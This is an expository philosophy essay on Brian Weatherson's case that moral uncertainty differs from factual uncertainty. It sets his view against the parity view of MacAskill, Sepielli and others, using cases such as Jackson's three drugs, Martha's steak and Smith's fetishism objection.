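# Brian Weatherson on why moral uncertainty differs from factual uncertainty

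## The case for treating moral and factual uncertainty alike

People often have to act without knowing everything that bears on whether the act is right. They may be unsure of an ordinary fact, such as whether a drug will cure a patient or kill him, which is factual uncertainty. Moral uncertainty arises when they know the relevant facts but do not know what they ought to do, because they are unsure which moral claim or theory is true. Most philosophers accept that factual uncertainty can change what a person ought to do, but they disagree about whether moral uncertainty can too.

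A driver who habitually runs red lights knows that any pedestrian he might hit matters morally, but not whether he will hit anyone. A diner who orders a steak knows that someone killed a cow for it, but not whether the death of a cow matters much morally. Both run some risk of doing something seriously wrong. Should the diner's doubt count against ordering the steak in the way that the driver's doubt counts against running red lights?

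The pair comes from *Running Risks Morally* (2014) by Brian Weatherson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, and his answer is no. The driver acts wrongly even if he never hits anyone, because he endangers people. If eating meat is in fact wrong, then the diner acts wrongly too, but the mere chance that it is wrong should not change what she orders or what others think of her. Weatherson later made this answer part of a wider theory in his book *Normative Externalism* (2019). Normative externalism is the view that the most important standards for judging acts and beliefs do not depend on what a person thinks, or has reason to think, those standards are. Normative internalists hold that they do.

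Weatherson concedes that his view of the diner is not particularly intuitive. A good deal can be said for the opposite view, the parity view, which holds that moral uncertainty bears on what one ought to do in much the same way as factual uncertainty. Peter (2020), in *Truth and Uncertainty in Political Justification*, counts Ted Lockhart, Alexander Guerrero, Andrew Sepielli and D. Moller among its defenders, and Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman among its opponents. Catholic theologians were already arguing in the sixteenth century about what to do when authorities disagreed on a moral matter, but modern philosophers neglected the question for a long time. The fullest recent defence of parity, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), was by their count only the second modern book on how to decide under moral uncertainty.

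### Jackson's three drugs

One can ask what a person ought to do given all the facts, including those she doesn't know, or given only the information she has. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, calls a norm objective if its demands depend only on how the world is, and subjective if they depend on the agent's uncertainty. For example, "Produce as much pleasure as possible" is objective, while "Produce as much pleasure as you can expect to" is subjective.

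In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson published a case in which the two questions get different answers. In Field's retelling in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, a doctor is treating a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug B will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs A and C would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which.

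Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Jackson's own, that a complete cure is worth 10, a partial cure 8 and death −1000, and that drug B is certain to produce a partial cure. A drug's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If drugs A and C are each equally likely to cure completely or kill, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −495.

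| Drug | If A is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −1000 | −495 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | −1000 | 10 | −495 |

So the doctor should prescribe B, even though she knows it is not the best drug available. A and C each have an even chance of being the best, so "choose whatever is most likely to be best" would also be bad advice. On these numbers, A would be a better choice than B only if she were more than 99.8 per cent sure that A was the cure.

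Philosophers describe this verdict in different ways. Some say that the doctor morally ought to prescribe B. Others say that she morally ought to prescribe whichever drug is in fact the cure, although a conscientious doctor in her position would not do so. Field points out that they can all agree that prescribing A or C would be reckless. Weatherson also accepts the verdict about the drugs, but he objects to extending it to moral doubt.

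### Expected moral value

In its most developed form the parity view takes over the doctor's calculation and puts moral theories where the possible facts were. A person has some credence in each theory, that is, a degree of confidence in it from 0 to 1. The expected moral value of an act is the value it has on each theory, weighted by her credence in that theory and summed:

EMV(act) = credence in T₁ × value on T₁ + credence in T₂ × value on T₂ + …

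She should then choose the act with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule, which they call maximizing expected choiceworthiness, for cases where the values that different theories assign to acts can be compared.

They also give a moral counterpart to Jackson's case. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. The whole vial would save Anne but leave her with a disability, at half her healthy level of welfare, or it would cure Charlotte completely. If Susan splits it, both will live at slightly under half their healthy level. She is sure that welfare should be combined by adding it up, but she gives equal credence to the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as a human's.

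| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug comes out much better overall than the alternatives, although on each view some other option is slightly better. MacAskill and colleagues think Susan would be morally reckless to do anything else.

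This commits them to distinguishing what Susan ought to do from what the true moral theory requires, since splitting the drug is at least slightly wrong on every theory she takes seriously. They offer two ways to understand the claim that she ought to split it. The "ought" might be a second-level moral one, about what to do when one is unsure what one ought to do at the level of ordinary moral theory. Or the claim might state what is rational for someone who cares about avoiding wrongdoing and cares more about avoiding serious wrongdoing.

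A variation on the case suggests that some such "ought" is needed. Suppose Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought hard about animals and explains her conclusions. Paying seems sensible, but whichever theory is true, paying and then doing the right thing is worse than doing the right thing without paying. The rule that Susan should do what is in fact right therefore cannot by itself explain why she should want the letter.

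The arithmetic depends on a common scale. Susan's two theories share one, since they differ only about whose welfare to count, but it is much less clear how to compare a wrong on a utilitarian theory with a wrong on a theory of absolute duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents maximizing expected utility as the orthodox response to uncertainty, but treats it as unclear how, if at all, the method extends to uncertainty about morality itself. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, defends a version of parity but reports that his own earlier method of comparison, which relied on the rival theories' shared rankings of acts, leads to contradiction. The comparison problem is serious for the formula but less serious for the broader claim that moral doubt matters to action. Weatherson does not rely on it, since he argues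 that everyone has to solve it, internalist or not.

MacAskill and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who would use different methods for deciding under moral and factual uncertainty. Propositions can be divided in many ways, such as into those about biology and those about other things, and these divisions do not normally affect how one should decide when unsure. It would be odd if moral propositions were the one exception.

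It makes sense to speak of the "chance" that a moral theory is true even if basic moral truths, unlike the effects of drugs, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either. Suppose a bet pays $1 if that digit is a 7. Someone who has not worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is, and should pay up to 10 cents for the bet. The ordinary calculation therefore works for uncertainty about a necessary truth.

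They also describe Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat a person, but uncertain whether chickens are persons in the morally relevant sense. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about which capacities make something a person. If only factual doubt counts, what she should eat could depend on which kind of doubt she has, and it might be worth a lot of money to find out, which seems bizarre. The case has some force because real doubts about animals are probably often mixed in this way.

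### Recklessness, guidance and blame

Another argument for parity starts from the reasons for caring about factual uncertainty. Podgorski finds three in the literature, concerning recklessness, guidance and blame, and defenders of parity say all three also apply to moral uncertainty.

The most immediate argument for treating the two alike is that ignoring either kind of uncertainty can be reckless. A doctor who prescribes drug A has recklessly risked her patient's life even if the drug happens to cure him. On the parity view, a diner who eats meat despite moral doubts is also being reckless. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2012), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, argues that even someone who thinks killing animals for food is probably permissible should not be certain of it. If it is wrong, it is wrong on roughly the scale of murder, and doing it offers no moral gain of similar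 size. The post concludes that one ought not to do it. Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, reasons similarly about a person who has examined every argument she knows against abortion and concluded that they all fail. He argues that she still has more to consider, because the risk that one of them succeeds can itself be a moral reason against the act.

The argument for parity applies even when someone has little confidence in the worrying moral view. Sepielli imagines a 1-in-1000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and a million-dollar device that would deflect it. Obviously we should build the device, even though it will almost certainly turn out to have been unnecessary. If a small probability of disaster can matter so much when the doubt is about asteroids, a defender of parity will ask why it should matter less when the doubt is about ethics.

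According to the guidance argument, people need norms they can use. "Prescribe whichever drug will cure the patient" doesn't help a doctor who can't tell which drug that is, but she can act on a norm that takes her uncertainty into account. Similarly, "Give the cow's life its true moral weight" is sound advice, but the diner doesn't know what that weight is. Philosophers dispute whether advice about action has to be usable in this way.

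Blame, too, seems to depend more on a person's information than on the facts. The doctor whose gamble succeeds may still deserve blame, even though she did what was in fact best. A doctor who withholds the curative drug because her evidence suggests it might well kill does not deserve blame. Guerrero's principle "Don't Know, Don't Kill" extends this to moral doubt. Under it, a person can be blameworthy for killing something that might have moral status, even if she does not know that it does.

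Cruder versions of the parity view also have trouble with blame. If only a person's own confidence mattered, a Nazi who felt very sure of his moral outlook could cite that confidence as an excuse, which Sepielli regards as absurd. On his account, blame depends on how well grounded the confidence is, and intermediate confidence in a moral claim can have better or worse grounds. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether their rule should use the credences a person actually has or those she ought to have. The parity view is stronger with the latter, because certainty that a person has reached by ignoring the arguments then doesn't count.

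### When caution costs nothing

Many of these examples involve enormous stakes, and a sceptic might suspect that the stakes are what make them persuasive. MacAskill and colleagues give another case that doesn't rely on numbers. Jane is at dinner and can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case neither dish is morally better. But she also finds it somewhat plausible that animal welfare does have moral value, which would make the risotto the better choice.

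In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is at least as good in every possibility and better in at least one. If the two moral views are the possibilities, the risotto dominates the foie gras. It seems very clear to MacAskill and colleagues that Jane would in some sense act inappropriately by ordering the foie gras, whether or not eating it is wrong. If so, there must be some norm that takes her moral uncertainty into account.

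The case avoids several difficulties. It needs no common scale for rival theories, and Jane's credence in the worrying view can be very small, as long as she has some. The pleasure of the meal doesn't matter either, because Jane loses nothing by playing safe. Martha, Weatherson's fuller version of the diner, prefers steak to tofu, so she would enjoy the safe meal less.

Still, the dominance case supports only a modest form of parity. It suggests that moral doubt matters when there is no reason against heeding it. A person could accept that and also think a moral risk matters far less than a factual risk of the same size.

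Cases as clear-cut as Jane's are also rare. Peter Singer has argued that people in rich countries are obliged to give a large part of their income to the very poor. MacAskill and colleagues argue that, for people who reject Singer's argument, giving usually doesn't dominate keeping the money. Although everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, these people usually have some credence in the view that spending the money on themselves, or on family and friends, is better all things considered. They therefore still have to weigh the two options.

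### The symmetry argument

From parity it is a short step to an argument against normative externalism as a whole. Weatherson calls it the symmetry argument, and Russell (2020), in a review of *Normative Externalism*, reports that he takes it to be the best argument for internalism. It goes as follows:

1. Moral uncertainty and factual uncertainty should receive very similar theoretical treatment. (This is the premise Weatherson denies.)
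2. Normative externalism treats them very differently: factual uncertainty can change what a person ought to do, and moral uncertainty cannot.
3. So normative externalism is mistaken.

Weatherson grants premise 2. He rejects premise 1 because he thinks intuitions about particular cases differ between the two kinds of uncertainty, and he distrusts the motive of someone who plays it safe only because the alternative might be morally wrong.

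## Weatherson's case for a difference, and his treatment of Jackson cases

The book defines normative externalism, in a passage Russell quotes, as the view that the most important standards for agents, and for their acts and beliefs, are "typically external" to the person judged. On this view, it can be right to hold people to a standard they reject, or even to one that nobody could reasonably expect them to accept. If their own standards are bad, violating them need not be wrong.

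The standard is external, but it can still refer to what a person knows. "Don't endanger people" does this, because whether an act endangers someone depends on how likely harm is, given the available information. An externalist can therefore hold the driver who runs red lights to that standard, whatever the driver thinks about the ethics of driving.

The words "most important" allow for other criticisms. In his 2014 paper, Weatherson considers someone who is almost sure that eating meat is wrong, eats it anyway, and is lucky that it turns out to be permissible. He calls this person a hypocrite and says that their willingness to give up on morality for a tastier lunch shows bad character. Martha, who has only a small doubt, is not a hypocrite on his account. By the time of the book, Russell reports, he had gone further and denied that hypocrisy is a vice.

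His target in 2014 is also fairly narrow. He calls it the "Might" Argument, and applies it both to Martha and to Agnes, who is twelve weeks pregnant and pretty sure that abortion is permissible. In Martha's case it runs:

1. Eating the steak might be morally wrong.
2. Eating vegetables is definitely permissible.
3. (A missing premise.)
4. So Martha should not eat the steak.

Rejecting this argument doesn't affect any other argument against eating meat or having an abortion, just as one can reject Pascal's Wager and still believe in God. Weatherson is also not talking about public policy, where a legislator who bans meat or abortion takes a serious moral risk with other people's liberty and so has no safe option. He does accept an argument that looks very similar. Suppose someone believes that killing is wrong because it kills a soul, and thinks there is a real chance that cows or foetuses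 have souls. Weatherson says she acts immorally if she still eats meat or has an abortion, because her doubt is about a fact. He admits he doesn't know how much of people's worry about meat and abortion is of this kind.

The simplest way to fill the gap at step 3 is a principle he calls ProbWrong, on which it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when the other option is definitely permissible. Suppose a woman is certain of ProbWrong, certain that eating vegetables is permissible and almost sure that eating meat is permissible too. If she knows all this about herself, she can deduce that eating meat is wrong for her. So she should be sure that it is wrong, and it was incoherent to be almost sure that it was permissible. This is strange, because being unsure about meat seems reasonable.

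The objection works only if the principle uses the same word for the risk and for the verdict. It doesn't apply to Ted Lockhart's version, which says that taking the risk is irrational, or to that of MacAskill and colleagues, who use a second-level "ought". Weatherson attacks the comparison that makes people look for such principles rather than refuting them one by one, since someone could always replace a refuted principle with another.

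### Arsenic and steak

Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is pretty sure it contains sweetener, but last week she had some arsenic in a similar bottle, and she isn't certain she threw it out. Martha has studied the biology and philosophy of eating meat and concluded that it isn't wrong, though she has doubts, as she would about any philosophical conclusion. Weatherson stipulates that both women are right. Both also know they have a safe option: Carla can leave out the sweetener, and Martha can order tofu. If either does wrong, it can only be because she is reckless.

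Weatherson condemns Carla if she uses the syrup, but he doesn't condemn Martha for eating the steak. Carla would risk killing people, whose lives matter. Martha knows what happened to the cow. She could be wrong only about how much it matters, and by stipulation she isn't.

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, explains a similar case in the same way. Barbara, a police officer, has promised her superior that she will practise her shooting. She is 90 per cent sure that the range is empty, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She shouldn't shoot, and the chance of killing someone is enough to explain why, without adding that shooting might be morally wrong. Harman does accept that moral opinions can be evidence about facts. If an adviser with sound moral views warns that pressing a button might be gravely wrong, someone who doesn't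 know what the button does learns that it might hurt somebody.

The example relies heavily on the stipulation that Martha is right. Readers who suspect that killing cows for food is wrong may find it hard to set that suspicion aside when they judge her. Weatherson grants that his view is unintuitive, so he needs some other sign that moral and factual ignorance differ. He finds one in how people should feel about their past mistakes.

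### Guilt, shame and excuses

Hannah takes her spouse to an anniversary dinner at a nice restaurant that has received bad supplies that day, and her spouse becomes very ill. Hannibal is a 1950s father with the sexist attitudes common then. He builds up a college fund for his son but not for his daughter, who can't afford college as a result. Saving for her as well would have left less for her brother.

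Both did what they believed was right, and both made things worse. When they discover their mistakes, Hannah should feel bad for her spouse but has no need to reproach herself. Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed, even though his attitudes were sincere and widely shared. Weatherson argues that the simplest explanation is that Hannibal did something wrong and Hannah did not. The standard for judging them takes account of Hannah's ignorance of the facts, but not of Hannibal's ignorance of morality. In *Against Symmetry*, the chapter of the book that answers the symmetry argument, Weatherson (2019) gives this as one of several intuitive differences between moral and factual uncertainty.

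But the two cases also differ in that Hannah had no reason to suspect the food, whereas Hannibal could see his daughter's interests. If Hannah had heard that the restaurant was making people ill and gone anyway, she would have reason to feel guilty too. Perhaps the contrast is really between innocent and careless ignorance. Hannibal is also certain, or close to it, so his case doesn't directly show how someone with doubts should act.

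Harman's argument addresses both points. If what people ought to do depends on their credences in moral claims, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to do what that view requires. But people are to blame only if they acted as they should not have, given their state of mind. The parity view therefore implies that people who are certain of false moral views are blameless when they act on them. Harman thinks this is clearly false. In her example, Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances are at stake. Even if he has thought about morality as much as most people do and listened to the arguments against his view, she says, he is still to blame for the killings, because he knows he is killing innocent people and doesn't care enough about that.

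The philosopher Gideon Rosen disagrees. Harman (2011), in *Does moral ignorance exculpate?*, presents his argument as starting from the case of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee thinking that it is sugar. If she isn't to blame for her ignorance, she isn't to blame for poisoning him. Rosen thinks the same is true of people who don't realise that they are acting wrongly, provided they have not mismanaged their beliefs. Harman replies in the later paper that such cases can be explained by a weaker principle, that people are to blame only if they know about the features of an act that make it wrong. This principle excuses Anne, who doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone, but it doesn't excuse Max, because he knows exactly what he is doing.

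Harman also gives a case involving doubt, in which Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent sure that he ought to keep the promise, but after listening to a conservative speaker he has a 10 per cent credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave moral wrong. If that wrong is grave enough, maximizing expected moral value would require him to refuse. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that Sue could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew his reason. The case is effective because the cautious choice, unlike ordering tofu, has a victim. A defender of parity can answer that Bob's credence in the speaker's view should be lower than 10 per cent. Harman considers a similar answer, on which only justified credences count. She replies that if trusting other people's testimony can justify a false moral view, Max might be justified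 too, and he would still be to blame.

Brian Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, says that one reason philosophers wanted an "ought" that depends on a person's information is that the relevant facts are often out of reach. Someone who offers a friend what look like painkillers may have no way of knowing that they are rat poison. Moral truths may be different. If the basic ones are a priori, meaning people can know them by reasoning alone, nothing in principle stops anyone from working them out. Hedden finds this plausible but doesn't argue for it, and he grants that such truths may be far from obvious.

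This difference seems too small to support the asymmetry view. People can also work out the thousandth digit of π by reasoning alone, but someone who has to bet on it before doing so should still treat it as uncertain.

Russell objects to the claims about blame. He proposes that people have a legitimate excuse if they did the best they could with the evidence they had, and should have had, before deciding what to do. This excuses many people who ate meat not so many years ago, but not Robespierre or ancient slave owners, who ignored the evidence in front of them. It would even excuse Huckleberry Finn for turning Jim in, if he had first honestly weighed what his elders had taught him against what he knew of Jim. Sepielli (2017), replying to Harman in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, gives the parity view a similar basis. On his account, the view specifies what would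 count as a person's best try at doing what she has objective reason to do.

Russell's test seems fairer than Harman's to people who tried hard and went wrong, but Russell allows that normative externalism could be true of wrongness even if it is false of blame. Weatherson similarly argues that even if moral ignorance sometimes excuses, it is at best an excuse for having done wrong, not a defence of the act. Hedden adds that an excuse doesn't create a special "ought". A brutal upbringing may reduce a man's blame for an assault, but there is no sense in which he ought to have committed it. So even if Russell is right about blame, that doesn't show that moral doubt changes what anyone ought to do.

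### A moral Jackson case

The book also uses a moral version of Jackson's drug case, which Russell describes, to test parity. A woman's friend wants a mid- to late-term abortion, but the woman doesn't know whether this is morally like killing a three-year-old child. She can help her friend get the abortion, turn her friend in to the authorities, or do nothing.

| Option | If the abortion is like murder | If it is not |
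|---|---|---|
| Help | She is an accomplice to murder | The right thing to do |
| Turn her in | The right thing to do | She betrays her friend and violates her autonomy |
| Do nothing | Not the best option, but no catastrophe | Not the best option, but no catastrophe |

If the abortion case worked like the drug case, the woman should do nothing. Weatherson says that she should help her friend or turn her in, depending on which is actually right. Yet he agrees that the doctor should prescribe drug B because, as Field explains his position, it is wrong to risk a patient's life over a minor skin condition. That rule applies to the doctor because of what she doesn't know about the drugs. No similar rule requires the woman to do nothing. She should be trying to stop the abortion if it is like murder, and helping her friend if it isn't.

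A defender of parity could object that this difference isn't enough, because by doing nothing the woman avoids both betraying her friend and contributing to a possible child's death. Weatherson would presumably answer that one of those risks isn't real, since the moral truth is already settled. But it is also already settled which of drugs A and C is deadly, and that doesn't help the doctor. The case mainly supports his view for readers who share his verdict. His view also implies that Susan should give her single vial entirely to whichever patient the true theory favours, which many people will find harder to accept.

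Martha's choice is not a Jackson case, because she knows that the tofu is fully permissible whether or not eating meat is wrong. In the Jackson cases, the doctor knows that drug B is not the best drug, and the woman with the pregnant friend knows that doing nothing is not the best thing to do. Someone could therefore agree with Weatherson that moral doubt never justifies an option known to be second best, and still think that Martha should choose the tofu.

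### Field's reply

Field thinks that there are genuine moral Jackson cases and that people in them should choose the safe option. In one case, Bill's vote will directly affect who wins an election. The Equality party and the Freedom party would each pursue one ideal at the expense of the other. Bill is sure that one would be very good and the other very bad, but he can't decide whether equality or freedom matters more. A third party would make public services slightly more efficient and do no great harm. In the other case, Tanishka is a doctor whose patient has Body Integrity Identity Disorder and wants her to remove his healthy left leg. If his autonomy matters more than preventing harm, she should amputate, but if preventing harm matters more, she should refuse and keep him under surveillance to stop him from trying it himself. She could instead refer him for psychiatric therapy, which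 would probably relieve some of his symptoms without curing him.

Field says that Bill should vote for the third party and Tanishka should suggest therapy. Both verdicts are plausible, and they show that caution under moral doubt can look less odd than it does in the abortion case. But real voters and doctors are also unsure about facts, such as what a party's policies would do or whether a patient would later regret an operation. Field stipulates that the doubt is about values, but some of the safe option's appeal may come from these factual doubts.

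She then tries to explain, without giving moral doubt any special status, why Martha seems to do nothing wrong. One explanation is that it is morally permissible to take some risks for one's own pleasure. For example, Amber wants to drive to an art gallery, although she knows there is a small chance she will harm someone on the way. Most people think it is permissible for her to go. If factual risks can be acceptable, then the acceptability of Martha's risk doesn't show that moral risks don't count.

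Field illustrates this by giving the steak 20 units of pleasure, the tofu 5, and eating steak a moral value of −10 if it is wrong. With a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong, the expected moral value of eating steak is 0.1 × −10 = −1, against 15 units of extra pleasure. If the two kinds of value can be added together, Martha may eat the steak even if she must strictly maximise expected value.

Field's other explanation is that Martha should order the tofu, but that people are unwilling to blame her if she doesn't. Three features of the case could account for this:

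- **Stakes.** One steak is a small matter. If Martha were deciding whether to eat meat and dairy products for the rest of her life, it would be much less clear that she was blameless.
- **Credence.** Field puts Martha's confidence that steak is permissible at 0.9, while Jackson's doctor has only 0.5 in either risky drug. Louise, who is much less sure than Martha and suspects herself of wishful thinking, seems more reckless.
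- **Evidence.** Nora is as confident as Martha, but she is a philosophy student who hasn't bothered to read the arguments and relies on what people around her think. She seems more open to criticism than Martha does.

These comparisons are a difficulty for Weatherson. Louise and Nora, like Martha, are right that they may eat steak, so on his view their doubts and carelessness should not affect whether they act wrongly. If readers judge them more harshly than they judge Martha, something about their moral beliefs seems to matter. He could say that the harsher judgment is about their character or their thinking, not about the act.

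But Field compares Martha with Jackson's doctor, and the comparison with Carla is harder to explain. Carla is "pretty sure" that her bottle contains sweetener. Her credence could easily be 0.9 as well, and she would still be reckless to use it. The main explanation is then the difference in stakes, since arsenic might kill several people and Martha is choosing one meal. The gallery example also depends on small probabilities. Drivers may take a tiny chance of killing someone, but nobody thinks Amber could accept a 10 per cent chance for the sake of some paintings.

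So the test is a diner with a 10 per cent credence that killing a cow is about as bad as killing a person. On Field's account she should order the tofu, because her stakes are now as high as Carla's. On Weatherson's she may order the steak if doing so is in fact permissible. Field has shown that Martha's case, as most people picture it, doesn't favour the asymmetry view, but not that the two views agree once the stakes are equal. Intuition about the diner seems to me less decisive than either side would like.

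Field also answers a worry about caution as a long-term policy. People who campaign against their society's moral views can rarely be certain that they are right. If acting on an uncertain moral view is reckless, then Rosa Parks, the American civil rights campaigner, looks reckless too. Field replies that disagreement should lower people's confidence only when it comes from their epistemic peers, people with the same evidence who are equally good at assessing it. A community with false moral views is unlikely to be free from bias, so its disapproval need not lower a campaigner's confidence much. Field assumes that Parks's beliefs rested on good evidence. Martin, who has picked up racist opinions on internet forums and shouts abuse at his Turkish neighbours, also defies his community, but he has no good evidence for his views.

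This explains why a well-informed reformer can be justifiably confident, but high confidence may not be enough to justify acting when the stakes also count. Suppose a reformer is 90 per cent sure that a protest would do good worth 10, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would be a grave wrong worth −200. The expected moral value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11, so by this formula she should stay at home. To avoid that result, a defender of parity must say either that her remaining doubt is unreasonable or that expected moral value is the wrong way to take it into account.

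## Whether moral hedging needs a bad motive

The main argument in Weatherson's 2014 paper starts with people who are unsure what is good for themselves, rather than with Martha. He assumes, as most philosophers would, that it is irrational to damage your own welfare, or take serious risks with it, when nobody gains.

Ricky is in Carla's position, except that he is baking the cake for himself. A slightly sweeter cake isn't worth a chance of dying, so using the unmarked bottle would be irrational.

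In an example of Weatherson's, Bob passes an art gallery on his way home. He knows the paintings are beautiful, but they leave him cold, and he has already learned what he can from them. His colleague holds a view, inspired by the philosopher G. E. Moore, that only love and the appreciation of beauty make a life go well. Bob is pretty sure this is wrong, and Weatherson stipulates that he is right and that welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship. Visiting the gallery would be almost no trouble, and it would do Bob a lot of good if his colleague were right. He walks home anyway, and Weatherson thinks this is perfectly rational.

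Bruce would enjoy the gallery, but he would enjoy an evening of video games with his friends more. He slightly suspects that John Stuart Mill was right to think "higher" pleasures, such as art, worth more than "lower" ones. He plays the games, and Weatherson thinks this choice is also rational.

One could argue that Bob should visit the gallery because skipping it might seriously damage his welfare, and it is irrational to risk one's welfare for no real gain. Weatherson replies that the last claim is ambiguous. It could mean that it is irrational for Bob to risk the things his welfare actually consists of. That is true, but skipping the gallery doesn't threaten his health, happiness or friendships. Or it could mean that it is irrational to risk anything that might turn out to be part of welfare. Only the second reading implies that Bob should visit the gallery, and Weatherson finds it much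 less plausible.

He arranges the cases in a grid, in which "normative uncertainty" covers doubt about what is good for oneself as well as doubt about morality:

| | Factual uncertainty | Normative uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to one's own welfare | Ricky | Bob, Bruce |
| Moral risk | Carla | Martha, Agnes |

Defenders of parity compare Martha with Carla because both might kill something that matters, but Weatherson compares her with Bob and Bruce because of the motive each would need to play safe. Bruce would have less fun at the gallery and wouldn't learn anything, so he could go only because he cared about his welfare as such, whatever that turned out to be. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and the case stipulates that she need not, so she could refuse the steak only because she cared about morality as such. Weatherson thinks there is something perverse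 about both motives.

Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, doesn't share the intuition about Bob. If Bob has good reason to take his colleague's theory seriously, an occasional dull visit to a gallery seems reasonable. Tarsney suspects that the visit looks silly because almost nobody believes that looking at paintings without enjoying them improves a life, and readers can't put that disbelief aside when they judge what Bob should do.

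Tarsney suggests a case with more plausible theories. People sometimes remember a painful experience that tapers off slowly as less unpleasant than a shorter, milder one that ends abruptly. So someone might wonder whether to aim for experiences that feel good at the time or ones she will look back on with satisfaction. Suppose she believes, correctly, that only the feelings at the time count, but she isn't certain. He thinks she could reasonably sometimes give up a little pleasure for a more satisfying memory.

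This weakens the analogy, but it may not be a pure case of hedging, since most people already want satisfying memories for their own sake. Another problem is that prudence and morality may not work alike, because, as Tarsney notes, people don't usually think of prudence as binding in the way morality is. So Bob might be free to ignore his colleague's theory even if Martha is not free to ignore the case against eating meat.

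### Smith on moral fetishism

The complaint about Martha's motive comes from Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). Someone wants to do the right thing *de re* if she wants to do something that is in fact right, whether or not she thinks of it as right. She wants to do it *de dicto* if she wants to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Hicks, in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, gives the example of two people who both ought to give their spare money to charity. Alicia has only the *de re* desire. She wants to give her money away and rarely thinks about her obligations. Albert, who has only the *de dicto* desire, would rather spend his money on himself, but he wants to do his duty and isn't sure whether it requires him to give.

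Smith wrote that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends and children. He called caring only about doing what one believes to be right, read *de dicto*, "a fetish or moral vice". Weatherson agrees. A good person who dives into a river to save a drowning child does it for the child, not because it is the right thing to do.

Smith used the complaint about fetishism against opponents who thought that a person could sincerely judge an act to be right and have no motivation to do it. He challenged them to explain why a good person's motives change when her moral opinions change, and argued that they could do so only by making her a fetishist. Tarsney points out that Smith's assumption that a good person's motives change in this way causes trouble for Weatherson. Suppose a utilitarian reads Kant and becomes convinced that she should keep her promises even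 when breaking them would make people happier. Smith would expect her, if she is good, to start caring about promises. But on Weatherson's view good people care about what in fact matters, and that doesn't change when they change their minds. So a good person could become convinced that something matters and remain indifferent to it. Weatherson can accept this, since he needs only the complaint about fetishism and takes no side in Smith's original dispute.

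### The dean and his advisers

Moller uses a different analogy to argue for taking moral risk seriously. Frank, the dean of a medical school, has to choose between two research plans, and the only difference between them is that plan A involves slightly less paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee are convinced that plan B is permissible, but four of them think that plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank has no time to look into it himself and generally trusts the committee. He chooses plan A to save himself the extra paperwork.

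Weatherson agrees that on the most natural reading Frank behaves badly, but he doesn't think this is because Frank ignores a moral risk. Considering the committee's report is part of a dean's job, and the four members must also have some reason to object. If they know something about the effects of plan A that Frank doesn't, he is taking a factual risk and should listen to them. If they instead know the same facts and merely hold a different moral theory, Weatherson says Frank should not take their concerns into account, because doing so would be fetishistic.

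To illustrate the second possibility, Weatherson supposes that Frank and his advisers all know which plan maximises expected utility, who could complain about each plan, and so on. Both plans pass every test, except that A violates Kant's categorical imperative. The four who object are committed Kantians who think they can answer the latest criticisms of Kant. Frank already knew about the violation, and he learns only that people he respects consider it decisive. Weatherson thinks this shouldn't matter to Frank at all.

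This version is easy to agree about partly because the disagreement now sounds like a scholarly quarrel. If the four told Frank that he had badly underestimated how seriously plan A wrongs the patients, he would learn no new fact about the plan, but ignoring their objection to avoid some paperwork would still seem callous. Weatherson says that if Frank knows why they object, choosing A for convenience shows a striking lack of character and judgment. In his view, though, Frank should weigh the plan's costs and benefits, not the risk that it is wrong.

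The dilemma is more effective against an example from MacAskill and colleagues. Someone must press one of two buttons without knowing what either does. On one moral theory, pressing either is right, while on the other, pressing the second is wrong. She should obviously press the first, and MacAskill and colleagues conclude that caring about rightness as such can make sense. But she doesn't know what the buttons do, so Weatherson can say that her uncertainty is at least partly factual.

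### What a hedger might care about

Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, denies that Martha would have to care about morality as such. If she has some credence that the cow's interests matter, she can care about those interests directly, though less than she would if she were sure. Weatherson says that she doesn't value them, but Sepielli thinks this sounds right only because it treats valuing as all or nothing. Similarly, it makes sense for Martha to drive to a shop that she doesn't believe is open if she thinks there is some chance that it is, even though most people would probably say that she wouldn't go.

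Smith himself later wrote that a rational person's motivation depends both on how important she judges something to be and on how sure she is. He thought that acting on an uncertain moral judgment was no more fetishistic than acting on a certain one. Martha might still explain her choice by saying that eating the steak could be wrong. Sepielli suggests that she would say this because mentioning only the cow's interests would make her sound more convinced than she is.

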